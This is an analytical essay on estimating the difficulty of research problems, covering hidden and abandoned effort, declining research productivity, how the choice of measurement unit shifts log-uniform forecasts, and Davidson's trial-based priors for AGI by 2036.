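A count of the people openly working on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1992 would have missed Andrew Wiles. Based on the earlier guesses for direct effort, the 8–10 researcher-years behind his proof, including its repair, are at most 2% of the total since 1637, but roughly half to three quarters of the work since Frey's suggestion. Leaving them out would hardly change the estimated difficulty of the whole problem, but it would make the last stage look much easier than it was.

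We can correct this count because Wiles succeeded and people asked him about his work. He had also tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem as a teenager and a student, then put it aside when he became a researcher because he could have spent years on it and got nowhere. Most people who tried it and put it aside have never been interviewed. If Wiles had failed after 1986, he might still have published useful results on elliptic curves, and a count by subject would have put them under the modularity conjecture.

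Abandoned attempts are the hardest hidden work to recover because often there are no notes or archives, and the record may not show that anyone tried the problem at all. Suppose 100 people each spend a year on a different problem. Ten succeed and publish, and the other ninety give up without reporting it. The record then contains ten problems, all solved within a year. Someone using it to judge a similar problem would expect success within a year, even though only one attempt in ten succeeded. Because the ninety failed attempts are missing altogether, no statistical adjustment of the recorded cases can recover how many there were.

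### Redacted evidence and undisclosed methods in 2026

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot estimate how many researcher-years they represent. METR's staff have seen the evidence, so they could give a fuller account if Anthropic later agrees.

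Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so nobody outside can count the agent-hours, the human work or the failed attempts.

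The announcement also shows the danger of relying on public failures. The companies describe the usual practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." This practice estimates difficulty by counting failed attempts, so it overestimates difficulty if a successful attacker keeps quiet. Before the announcement, outsiders would have assumed that all past effort had failed to find these weaknesses. We still don't know whether anyone found them earlier.

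Two separate discoveries in recent months suggest that the weaknesses were within reach of the best models. They are weaker evidence than two discoveries by unrelated groups would be, since the companies' models may have similar training and abilities. It would also help to know how many other systems the models attacked without success.

### Putting bounds on hidden effort

Budgets and staff lists give an upper limit on the effort a problem has received in secret. An agency with 200 mathematicians cannot put more than 200 researcher-years a year into one problem, and if it has twenty problems of similar importance, ten a year is a better guess (these figures are also invented). The limit can be far above the true effort. The Manhattan Project's total budget, for example, was 25 times what it spent on Los Alamos. The apparent limit may also be too low, if a secret programme hides its staff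 under another department's budget.

Researchers can estimate how many attempts were abandoned by asking a random sample of their peers what they have tried. If those sampled recall 20 attempts on a problem and published 10 of them, the true number is about twice the published number. People forget brief attempts and may not admit to embarrassing ones, so this estimate is probably too low. The survey also requires a list of people who might have tried the problem, which is hard to compile for a famous puzzle that attracts amateurs.

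Rates of independent rediscovery offer another check. If a secret group makes one important discovery every two years, and outsiders take six years to catch up, about three of its discoveries will be unknown to the public at any time. The GCHQ reports suggest leads of three to six years, and differential cryptanalysis suggests a lead of at least fourteen. But outsiders caught up in all these cases. Ellis wrote that his account would mention only techniques that were already public, so anyone comparing his list with the open literature would find that outsiders had rediscovered everything on it, whatever else GCHQ knew. Secrets that outsiders have not yet rediscovered are censored cases in the statistical sense, and leaving them out makes the average lead look too short.

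Secret work may be common even when the open literature records few rediscoveries, because someone who made a discovery in secret may have to stay silent when another person publishes it, as Cocks did for twenty years.

Even a wide range for hidden work can be useful when the public count is large. If 5,000 researcher-years are on record and the hidden part is between 500 and 10,000, the total is between 5,500 and 15,000. With an upper limit of 1,000,000 researcher-years, someone with access to all the earlier work has between a 1 in 28,600 and a 1 in 63,000 chance of succeeding with one more researcher-year. The guesses about hidden work differ by a factor of 20, but the resulting chances differ by a factor of only 2.2. If only 50 researcher-years were on record, the same guesses would give totals from 550 to 10,050, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the hidden part.

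## Whether a year of research now achieves less

Even a complete count of the years of research spent on a problem, including secret work, would add together years from different decades. The total makes sense only if a year of research in 2026 achieves about as much as a year did in 1976. Many economists believe that progress now takes far more research than it used to, which they usually describe as ideas getting harder to find.

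### Research productivity since the 1930s

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the number of effective researchers, so it halves if a field needs twice as many of them to keep improving at the same rate.

Bloom and colleagues calculated it for the whole American economy and for a range of products and firms. They measured the economy's progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. For chips they used growth in transistors per chip, for crops growth in yield per acre, for drugs the number approved each year, and for firms growth in sales.

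| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.3% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% |
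| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |
| Listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 11.1% |

Most of the fall in research productivity comes from growth in research effort, not from slower progress. In the American economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23, while economic growth slowed by less than a factor of 2. Research productivity falls by 5.3% a year and so halves every 13 years, which means the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

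The crop figures count only research on better seed. Adding research on crop protection reduces the yearly fall to 6.2% for corn, 4.4% for soybeans and 3.3% for wheat, and turns it into a rise of 1.3% for cotton. In medicine, the yearly fall in years of life saved per paper ranged from 0.6% for all papers on cancer to 10.1% for clinical trials for breast cancer.

National totals alone could mislead, because if an economy doubles both its researchers and its range of products, each product has as many researchers as before, and research on each may be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues studied single products to rule this out, and their results for chips and corn are good evidence against this possibility.

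The results for firms are weaker. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, although research productivity still fell 9–10% a year when Bloom and colleagues relaxed that rule. A more serious problem is that many firms grow fast when they are young and then slow down, whatever their researchers do.

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same method to German firms between 1992 and 2017. Research productivity fell by an average of 5.2% a year, very close to the American figure, with estimates ranging from 2.4% to 7.8% depending on the measure of progress. However, the German survey was voluntary, and at most 1,317 of nearly 65,000 firms had records long enough to use. Among Chinese listed firms, research productivity fell by 23.8% a year between 2001 and 2019, while research effort grew by more than 20% a year. Boeing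 and Hünermund warn against extrapolating this decline, since it had slowed to 7.3% a year in the 2010s.

### How past discoveries affect new ones

The model by Charles Jones that contains the duplication exponent λ also has an exponent for past discoveries, φ:

yearly improvement in technology = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology they start from and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, dividing by A and then by R gives

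research productivity = δ × A^(φ − 1)

When φ is 1, research productivity stays constant, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage for ever. When φ is below 1, research productivity falls as technology advances. Steady growth then requires more and more researchers:

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / (1 − φ)

Past discoveries hinder research only if φ is negative, in which case each researcher adds less than before in absolute terms. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help each researcher add more than before in absolute terms, but not enough to maintain the same percentage growth.

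Bloom and colleagues estimated 1 − φ by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of technology. For chips, this gives 6.8% / 35%, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, it gives 3.4, so φ is −2.4.

| φ | Absolute progress per researcher after technology doubles | Percentage growth per researcher after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
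| 0.8 (chips) | 1.7 times | 0.87 times |
| 0 | unchanged | 0.5 times |
| −2.4 (US economy) | 0.19 times | 0.09 times |

By this measure, returns diminish far less in chip research than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity still fell faster in chips because the industry kept hiring and so advanced through many more doublings.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) objects that this model can match any history if one picks a suitable exponent φ for each industry and period. The objection is fair, since Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a φ of −6.2 for corn seed and 0.8 for chips. φ therefore summarizes what happened in a field better than it explains it.

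### Percentages as a yardstick

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that progress is getting harder by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. He added that people are now so much richer that it is no surprise if an innovation does less for their well-being. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They define an idea as a constant percentage improvement, and say that in some ways a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

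For chips, output per researcher fell if progress is measured by the growth rate, but rose if it is measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. If 18 times as many researchers kept up that pace, each one added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971.

The choice between percentages and absolute amounts matters much less elsewhere. Crop yields only about doubled, so measuring progress in bushels instead of percentages would reduce the 52-fold fall for corn to roughly 26-fold. The figures for drugs and years of life saved already measure absolute amounts, and most of them fell too. DeLong's question therefore weakens the best-known example more than the general claim.

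### Progress that the statistics miss

Productivity figures depend on price indices, which are supposed to account for improvements in quality. If a computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, statisticians should record a fall in price and a rise in output. *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation–Productivity Relationships* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that they often understate both. Between 1997 and 2023, computer prices fell by 5.0% a year in the US producer price index and by 12.9% a year in the consumer price index, which adjusts more fully for quality.

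Using the consumer indices raises measured productivity growth in manufacturing from 0.6% to 1.2% a year. It also doubles the estimated link between research and later productivity. When an industry's ratio of research spending to sales is one standard deviation higher, its productivity grows about 0.8 percentage points faster, instead of 0.4. Most of this comes from computers and electronics, and the link is much weaker without them.

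The slowdown remains after the correction. Corrected growth in manufacturing fell from 2.0% a year in 1997–2009 to 0.5% in 2009–2023. Industries outside manufacturing make up most of the American economy, and the correction slightly lowers their growth, from 1.0% to 0.8% a year. Even if the whole economy were now growing at twice the official rate and the early figures were right, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold, rather than 41-fold.

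### Research with other aims

Some research spending may go towards aims that the chosen measure of progress leaves out. An engineer who reduces a chip's power use adds to research effort but not to the number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) develop a similar idea with census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They find that the revenue a firm gains from an extra dollar's worth of accumulated research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. They argue that research has become more effective, but its results go out of date sooner because rivals replace them. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979, soon faced more than 18 competitors, and Lotus displaced it after 1983. All those firms' work counts as research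 effort, though much of it went into taking customers from one another.

They infer that research ages faster, rather than observing it directly. They do so partly by elimination, because interest rates and the after-tax cost of research fell while returns rose, and partly from how firms respond to their rivals' spending. They also argue that if research productivity were really falling by 8–10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their budgets. This argument is less convincing, because demand can grow fast enough to make harder research worth paying for, as Bloom and colleagues think happened with chips.

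If this explanation is right, a count of the research effort on a scientific problem should leave out research aimed at taking customers from rivals and include the remaining hours at full value.

### Patents and growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth also lowers measured research productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a seed company that keeps inventing better varieties, but farmers don't buy them, perhaps because new seeds are risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research had worked.

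Fort and colleagues therefore separate the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth. They use patents as a measure of ideas, and match them to census records for nearly all private American employers since 1977. By the 2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar as in the late 1970s. Among stock-market companies alone, the ratio fell, which may explain why studies limited to them found a decline. (Dividing by wages instead of consumer prices would probably make the rise larger, because skilled wages grew faster.)

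They also found that a 10% increase in a firm's research budget was associated with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.6% more at the end. They adjusted patenting for research inputs in 18 ways and found a clear, steady decline in only two. But one of those two is the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending.

A patent, like a paper, may represent less progress than it used to. To check this, Fort and colleagues counted the citations that patents received from other firms. They also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both counts rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged in the 1990s and then fell most of the way back.

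In the 2026 version of their paper, Fort and colleagues find no weakening in how effectively patents lead to growth, although Ando and colleagues took the April 2025 version to suggest one. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. But the growth that firms had in common, whatever their patents, declined after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets that let less productive firms keep their customers.

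The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because a steady number of patents per researcher is compatible with a φ below 1. Suppose the stock of patents triples (an invented figure) while patents per researcher rise by half. The percentage each researcher adds to the stock then halves, and φ is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 0.37. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can produce more patents without raising the growth rate of patents. Their results are strong evidence that researchers still produce inventions at the old rate, but don't show that the old number of researchers could sustain the old percentage growth.

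### Harder problems or less productive hours

Research productivity can fall for two different reasons. A VoxEU column on Bloom and colleagues' findings compares research to drilling for oil in ever trickier rock. On this view, the remaining problems are harder because people solved the easy ones first, but an hour of work achieves as much on a given problem as it ever did. Research could also become less effective, so that an hour of work achieves less even on a problem that has not changed.

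There is reason to discount recent effort only if researchers now achieve less in a year on equally hard problems. If a year achieves less because the problems themselves are harder, each researcher-year spent on a problem still counts in full, but problems solved long ago become a poor guide to those still open, which are probably harder.

Suppose people have spent 5,000 researcher-years on a problem in four periods of 13 years: 500, 1,000, 1,500 and then 2,000 (invented figures). If only the rock has become harder, the total is simply 5,000. If the whole national decline comes from less productive hours, a year of work in each period is worth half as much as in the period before. Measured in researcher-years of the first period, the total is

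500 + 1,000/2 + 1,500/4 + 2,000/8 = 1,625

The same discount applies to new work, so a researcher-year in the next period is worth a sixteenth of one in the first. The table uses Cotton-Barratt's formula with an upper limit of 1,000,000 researcher-years of first-period quality.

| Assumption | Effort so far | Worth of a new researcher-year | Chance of success per new researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
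| Work keeps its full value | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 26,500 |
| Value falls by 1.2% a year | 3,700 | 0.54 | 1 in 38,700 |
| Value halves every 13 years | 1,625 | 0.06 | 1 in 167,000 |
| Value halves, but only past work is discounted | 1,625 | 1 | 1 in 10,400 |

The last row shows the result of discounting recent work but not future work, which is an easy mistake to make. Discounting recent work shrinks the count, which makes the problem look more promising. But the same discount makes future work less effective, and this more than cancels the gain. Here the mistake overstates the chance of success 16-fold.

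The 13-year halving is an extreme case. It would mean that today's researchers get a sixteenth as much done on the same task as researchers did in the early 1970s, which is hard to believe of people with modern computers. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability has fallen by 1.2% a year, which is a more reasonable discount for a field that has expanded in the same way. This discount should not be applied to effective researchers, because pay already reflects some of the fall.

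Other changes may have made research hours less productive. In 2009 Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent later in life and working in larger teams, and argued that people now have to learn more before they can contribute. A count of researcher-years leaves out study before a career starts but includes learning on the job, which advances the problem only indirectly.

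Better tools, by contrast, make a year of research achieve more. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas are getting harder to find while people are getting better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. If better tools doubled what an hour of work achieves, a 41-fold fall in research productivity would mean that the same percentage improvement had become 82 times as hard. Recent hours should then count for more than old ones, and AI could widen this gap.

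### How to tell the causes apart

Research productivity depends on both how hard the next advance is and how much an hour of work accomplishes, so data on growth rates and researcher numbers cannot separate the two. The most direct test would hold the task fixed by giving today's researchers problems that were solved decades ago and comparing the hours they need with old laboratory records. The problems would have to be obscure enough that the researchers have not learned the answers. Running the test with and without modern tools would also show how much of any change is due to the tools.

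Comparing fields of different ages would also help. If research hours have become less productive in every field, a new field should start with low productivity. If instead old fields have used up their easy problems, a new field's productivity should start high and then decline. A field that stopped for twenty years and restarted would be especially useful, because time would have passed without using up its easy problems.

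The existing evidence mostly suggests that problems have become harder. Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. In drug research, it had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then more than doubled by 2014. Breakthrough patents surged with personal computers and the internet. A steady decline in what an hour of research achieves would not produce these reversals, although changes in what people chose to work on might. Researchers also seem to get about as much done in a year as before, judging by the number of patents firms get per research dollar and Leibel's finding that scientists' credited output of papers has hardly changed. This assumes that a patent or a paper still takes the same amount of work.

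Among the crops, research productivity fell most for corn, where research grew about as much as anywhere, and least for cotton, where it grew less. This pattern does not by itself add further support, because productivity is calculated by dividing yield growth by research effort. If yields had risen at the same rate regardless of spending, productivity would still have fallen most for the crops whose research grew fastest.

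## How the choice of unit changes the inferred chance of success

The unit used to measure effort doesn't change how hard a problem is, so two people with the same beliefs about it should agree on the chance of success even if one counts researcher-years and the other counts dollars. They will agree if one of them converts the whole probability distribution, including its limits, into the other's unit. They may disagree if each instead assumes a new log-uniform distribution in their preferred unit, because a distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale in one unit may not be flat in another.

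### Scaling, powers and fixed additions

Counting person-months instead of researcher-years multiplies past effort, future effort and the upper limit by 12, and the 12 cancels:

ln(12z′/12z) / ln(12y/12z) = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Any other constant cancels too, such as a reference wage that is too low by the same proportion every year.

Raising every quantity to a power k also leaves the chance of success unchanged, because it multiplies both logarithms by k, which then cancels. The duplication exponent λ cancels in this way when a field grows steadily, and so does a steady fall in what a researcher-year achieves. If yearly effort grows at a continuous rate g and the value of a researcher-year falls at a slower rate d, the adjusted total is proportional to the raw total raised to the power (g − d)/g. With growth of 10% and a fall of 5.3%, the power is 0.47. For the usual 5,000 researcher-years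 and a limit of 1,000,000, the limit is 200 times the raw effort but only 12 times the adjusted effort, and the next doubling of raw effort multiplies adjusted effort by only 1.39. The chance of success is ln 1.39 / ln 12, which is still 13%. Switching between two deflators whose growth rates differ by a constant amount doesn't change the result either. The cancellation fails if growth is uneven, or if someone discounts past effort without converting the limit.

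Davidson uses a power law to relate research to its results. In Charles Jones's growth model, with λ at 1 and φ below 1, the level of technology is proportional to cumulative researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in researcher-years then raises technology by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ is 0.5 and 5.1% if φ is 0.8, the estimate for chips. Someone who thinks every 1% improvement in AI is equally likely to be the decisive one should therefore think the same of every 1% increase in researcher-years, whatever the value of φ.

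Adding a fixed amount does change the odds. Suppose outside work has replaced 5,000 researcher-years of dedicated effort, and we add that amount to the past total, the future total and the limit. The chance that the next 5,000 researcher-years bring success falls from 13% to ln(15,000/10,000) / ln(1,005,000/10,000), or 8.8%. The addition doubles the past total but barely changes the limit, so it compresses the lower end of the logarithmic scale much more than the upper end. If the addition were 1,000,000 researcher-years, as it might be under a rule that counts everything a solution depends on, the chance would be 0.7%.

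### Effort that grows exponentially

If total effort grows by the same percentage every year, each year covers an equal stretch of the logarithmic scale. A log-uniform prior over effort is then a uniform prior over calendar time:

chance of success in the next s years = s × ln(1 + g) / ln(y/z)

where g is now the yearly growth of the total. This differs from a log-uniform prior over calendar time, which gives the first century of work as much chance of success as the following nine centuries together if the range starts at ten years.

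Suppose people have worked on a problem for 25 years, and someone who counts calendar years sets the limit at 1,000. The chance of success in the next ten years is ln(35/25) / ln(1,000/25), or 9%. Someone else counts 5,000 researcher-years, sees the total growing by 21% a year and sets the limit at 1,000,000. In ten years the total will be about 33,600, so the chance is ln 6.73 / ln 200, or 36%. (All the inputs are invented.)

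The two people chose very different limits as well as different units, so the fourfold gap can't be attributed to the unit alone. At 21% growth, the total reaches 1,000,000 researcher-years in 28 years, when the field is 53 years old. A limit of 1,000 years would correspond to about 10⁸⁴ researcher-years, which is absurd. The table gives both people the same limit, converted into each unit.

| Future effort | Shared limit | Log-uniform in calendar years | Log-uniform in researcher-years |
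|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 21% a year | 53 years, or 1,000,000 researcher-years | 45% | 36% |
| Total grows 21% a year | 1,000 years, or 10⁸⁴ researcher-years | 9% | 1% |
| Yearly effort stops growing | about 1,170 years, or 1,000,000 researcher-years | 9% | 19% |

If growth continues, the calendar count gives the higher chance when both calculations share a limit, so the difference between the original limits accounts for more than the whole gap. In the last row, the field keeps working at last year's rate of about 870 researcher-years a year. The two original limits then roughly agree, and counting researcher-years doubles the chance, because ten more years add 40% to the time spent but 174% to the work done. Anyone who uses both original limits is in effect assuming that the field stops growing in one calculation and keeps growing in the other.

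If effort grows exponentially, a Pareto distribution over effort gives the same chance of success every year, however long people have failed. With annual growth of 21% and α at 0.19, the value that matched the box in the first worked example, that chance is 3.6% a year, or 30% over ten years. Under the box, the chance also starts at 3.6% a year, but it rises as effort approaches the limit.

In mathematics, the yearly chance of success may be constant. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that people prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, and infers that returns to effort are roughly logarithmic. Davidson cites a yearly chance of about 1 in 170, from the research group AI Impacts. If mathematical effort grew by 4% a year (an invented figure), α would be about 0.15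 and each doubling of effort would settle 10% of the open conjectures. This is a power law, but over a few doublings it is hard to distinguish from logarithmic returns.

### A tenfold undercount

Suppose the records show 5,000 researcher-years on a problem, but people have really spent 50,000. How this undercount affects the odds of success depends on what happens to the limit and on what we want to know.

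| Chance of success in | 5,000 spent, limit 1,000,000 | 50,000 spent, limit 1,000,000 | 50,000 spent, limit 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next doubling of effort | 13% | 23% | 13% |
| The next 5,000 researcher-years | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| The next ten years, at 21% growth | 36% | 64% | 36% |

With the limit fixed at 1,000,000, correcting the count raises the chance of success in the next doubling, as in the first worked example, but that doubling now takes ten times as much work. A funder who can pay for only 5,000 more units of work has a 3% chance of success, and the undercount made it look four times as likely. Someone using the undercount to forecast when the problem will be solved would have been too pessimistic, provided that the unrecorded work is growing as fast as the recorded work.

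The last column assumes that the limit came from earlier problems whose records were also ten times too low. Correcting both figures multiplies each by ten, so the chances for the next doubling and the next ten years stay the same. The funder's chance falls even further, because the funder is offering actual researcher-years, each of which is a smaller share of the true total than of the recorded total.

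### Davidson's trials

Davidson's 2021 report is the fullest attempt to compare units on a real problem. He estimated the probability that somebody would build AGI by 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. He defined AGI as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He treated research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, one has some belief about that chance, and every failure lowers it. Four inputs determine the answer:

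- the first-trial probability, or how likely the first trial was to succeed
- the starting date, usually 1956
- the definition of a trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures lower the estimate

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed. With ten virtual successes the estimate falls only to 1/110, which he thought too stubborn. With a tenth of one, it collapses to 1/1,100. He mostly used one, which gives 1/200. With that choice, there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, and multiplying the chances of failure gives a simple formula for the next m trials:

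chance of success = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With 64 failed years and 16 more to come, it gives a chance of success of 16/81, or 20%. Its 50% chance of success in the first year is far too high, so Davidson looked at four kinds of comparable cases. Eleven ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the bias of listing successes, he estimated a 25% chance within a century, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. He inferred an upper limit of 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transform society, and a limit of 1/100 from the number of other transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. Mathematical conjectures gave 1/170, but he put the least weight on them. He chose 1/300, which gives 16/379, or 4%, for trials of one calendar year.

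### Linking researcher-years to calendar years

In the researcher-year version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Davidson had no direct evidence of how likely such a step was to succeed, so he derived the probability from the calendar figure. He took a field's typical growth rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in effective researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. He set the first-trial probability so that an AI field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as in the calendar version.

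AI research had grown by about 11% a year, judging by published papers. A year of 11% growth contains ln 1.11 / ln 1.043, or 2.5, times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth, so each year of AI research counts as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure become 159 equivalent years, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. It doubles instead of rising 2.5-fold because faster growth also increases the number of failed trials.

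Because of how the method is set up, counting researcher-years changes the forecast only if AI grows at an unusual rate, and the size of the change depends on what rate one considers usual. When Davidson took 8.6% as the usual rate, which is at the high end for individual fields, the chance was 5.1%, hardly more than the calendar figure. The choice of usual rate has the same role here as the conversion of limits in the earlier example.

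He considered giving each researcher-year, instead of each 1% increase, the same chance of success. In a growing field, this concentrates the probability of success in a few decades, and the chance for the following year never falls, even after a very long run of failures. With 11% growth, that chance would settle at about 10% a year. He found it unreasonable to remain as hopeful as before after a thousand years of failure despite growing effort. The same objection applies to the Pareto distribution over effort. It has less force over a few decades, and no field could grow by 11% a year for a thousand years.

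### Linking computation to researcher-years

For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to use the total for all AI research, but that is harder to measure. He began with what $1 would buy in 1956 and ended with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost around $4.6 million. Between those years, the price of computation fell by a factor of 10¹¹. He expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and spending on the largest system to reach between $100 million and $100 billion.

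He also needed to convert between computation and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The next table converts all three units into equivalent years, where one equivalent year is a year of work in a field that grows by 4.3%.

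| Unit | Failed, 1956–2020 | Expected, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Computation, $100 million system | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Computation, $100 billion system | 193 | 69 | 12% |

His central figure for computation is 15%, higher than the average of about 10% for the last two rows, because it also includes three methods based on biology. The first assumes a 50% chance of success by the time a system uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations, and gives 12%. The second assumes a 50% chance by the 10⁴¹ operations that our ancestors' brains performed during evolution, but no chance below 10²¹, and gives 18%. The third uses a log-uniform distribution between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, with a fifth of the probability assigned to higher values, and gives 22%.

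The two highest figures depend mainly on the starting point. The largest system had passed 10²¹ operations only recently, so there are almost no failures to lower the estimated chance of success. The choice of unit therefore explains only part of the often-quoted rise from 4% to 8% to 15%. With the same starting date and linked first-trial probabilities, the figures are closer to 4%, 8% and 10%.

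The starting date also matters more in some units than in others. Moving it to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's, raises Davidson's high estimate from 9% to 12% in calendar years, but from 15% to 25% in researcher-years. Counting in a fast-growing unit gives more failures before 2000, so ignoring them makes a larger difference.

### The figures in late 2026

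These numbers are now mainly useful for showing how sensitive a forecast is to its unit. As time passes without AGI, the framework can only lower the chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson calculated that his overall 8% would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. Repeating the calculations for the end of 2026, with the same growth rates, gives 3% if effort is measured in calendar years and 5% if it is measured in researcher-years.

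These lower figures account only for the passing of time, not for how much AI has improved since 2021. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do, and warned that people who trust such evidence should rely less on his figures. When he wrote, surveys of experts and a draft forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra gave higher chances than his for the coming decades.

### Whether the trials are real

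Nobody ran a trial in 1957 that had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI. A reader of Epoch AI's guide to the model called the prior "useless", doubting that it makes sense to speak of a first trial, let alone to give it a probability that bears on all the later ones. Research also builds on earlier work, so success was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, but the model gives the first year the highest chance of success.

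Davidson conceded that the trials are unrealistic and offered three replies. One is to start the count later, once success has become conceivable. Another is to require that several independent tasks all succeed. When he tried this, holding the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the extra tasks make early success less likely and shift that probability to later decades. But the calculation assumes only that at least one task remains unsolved. If we knew that three independent tasks had all remained unsolved after 64 years of work, the chance would be below 1%, even if each had begun with Laplace's optimistic 50%.

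His third reply is that the trials are dispensable. They produce a distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and we can judge that distribution directly. He expected other reasonable distributions with the same starting beliefs to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that his argument for this was inconclusive. This is the best of the three replies, because the formula m / (N + n + m − 1) gives almost the same answer if we divide every year into twelve trials and adjust N to match. But the answer still depends on N, which represents a belief about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

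### Whether the first-trial probability decides everything

The more damaging objection is that the first-trial probability drives the result. The table shows its effect next to that of the unit.

| First-trial probability, per calendar year | Calendar years | Researcher-years, 11% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 16% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 3.3% |

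Going down a column changes the chance by a factor of five to eight, while going across a row changes it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Davidson agreed that this input is both the most important and the hardest to pin down, and he described all his arguments for its value as fairly weak. (Epoch AI gives his preferred value as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. The value is 1/300.)

He still concluded that past failure limits how optimistic one can be but does little to support pessimism. Even Laplace's 50% leads to only a 20% chance by 2036, while someone who started at 1/1,000 would have moved only to 1/1,064 after 64 years of failure. A very low forecast must therefore come from having expected, before anyone tried, that AGI would take many centuries. People who say that AGI is far off because researchers have failed for so long are relying on that earlier belief.

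### One unit or an average of several

Davidson averaged across his units, giving each a 30% weight and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, which led to his overall figure of 8%. The low and high versions, with other weights and inputs, gave 1% and 18%. The case for averaging is that nobody knows which input drives progress, so picking one unit treats a guess as a fact. He would give more weight to units that use more information about the research, and less to those that need speculative steps. Calendar years deserve more weight if one has already allowed for rapid growth when choosing the first-trial probability.

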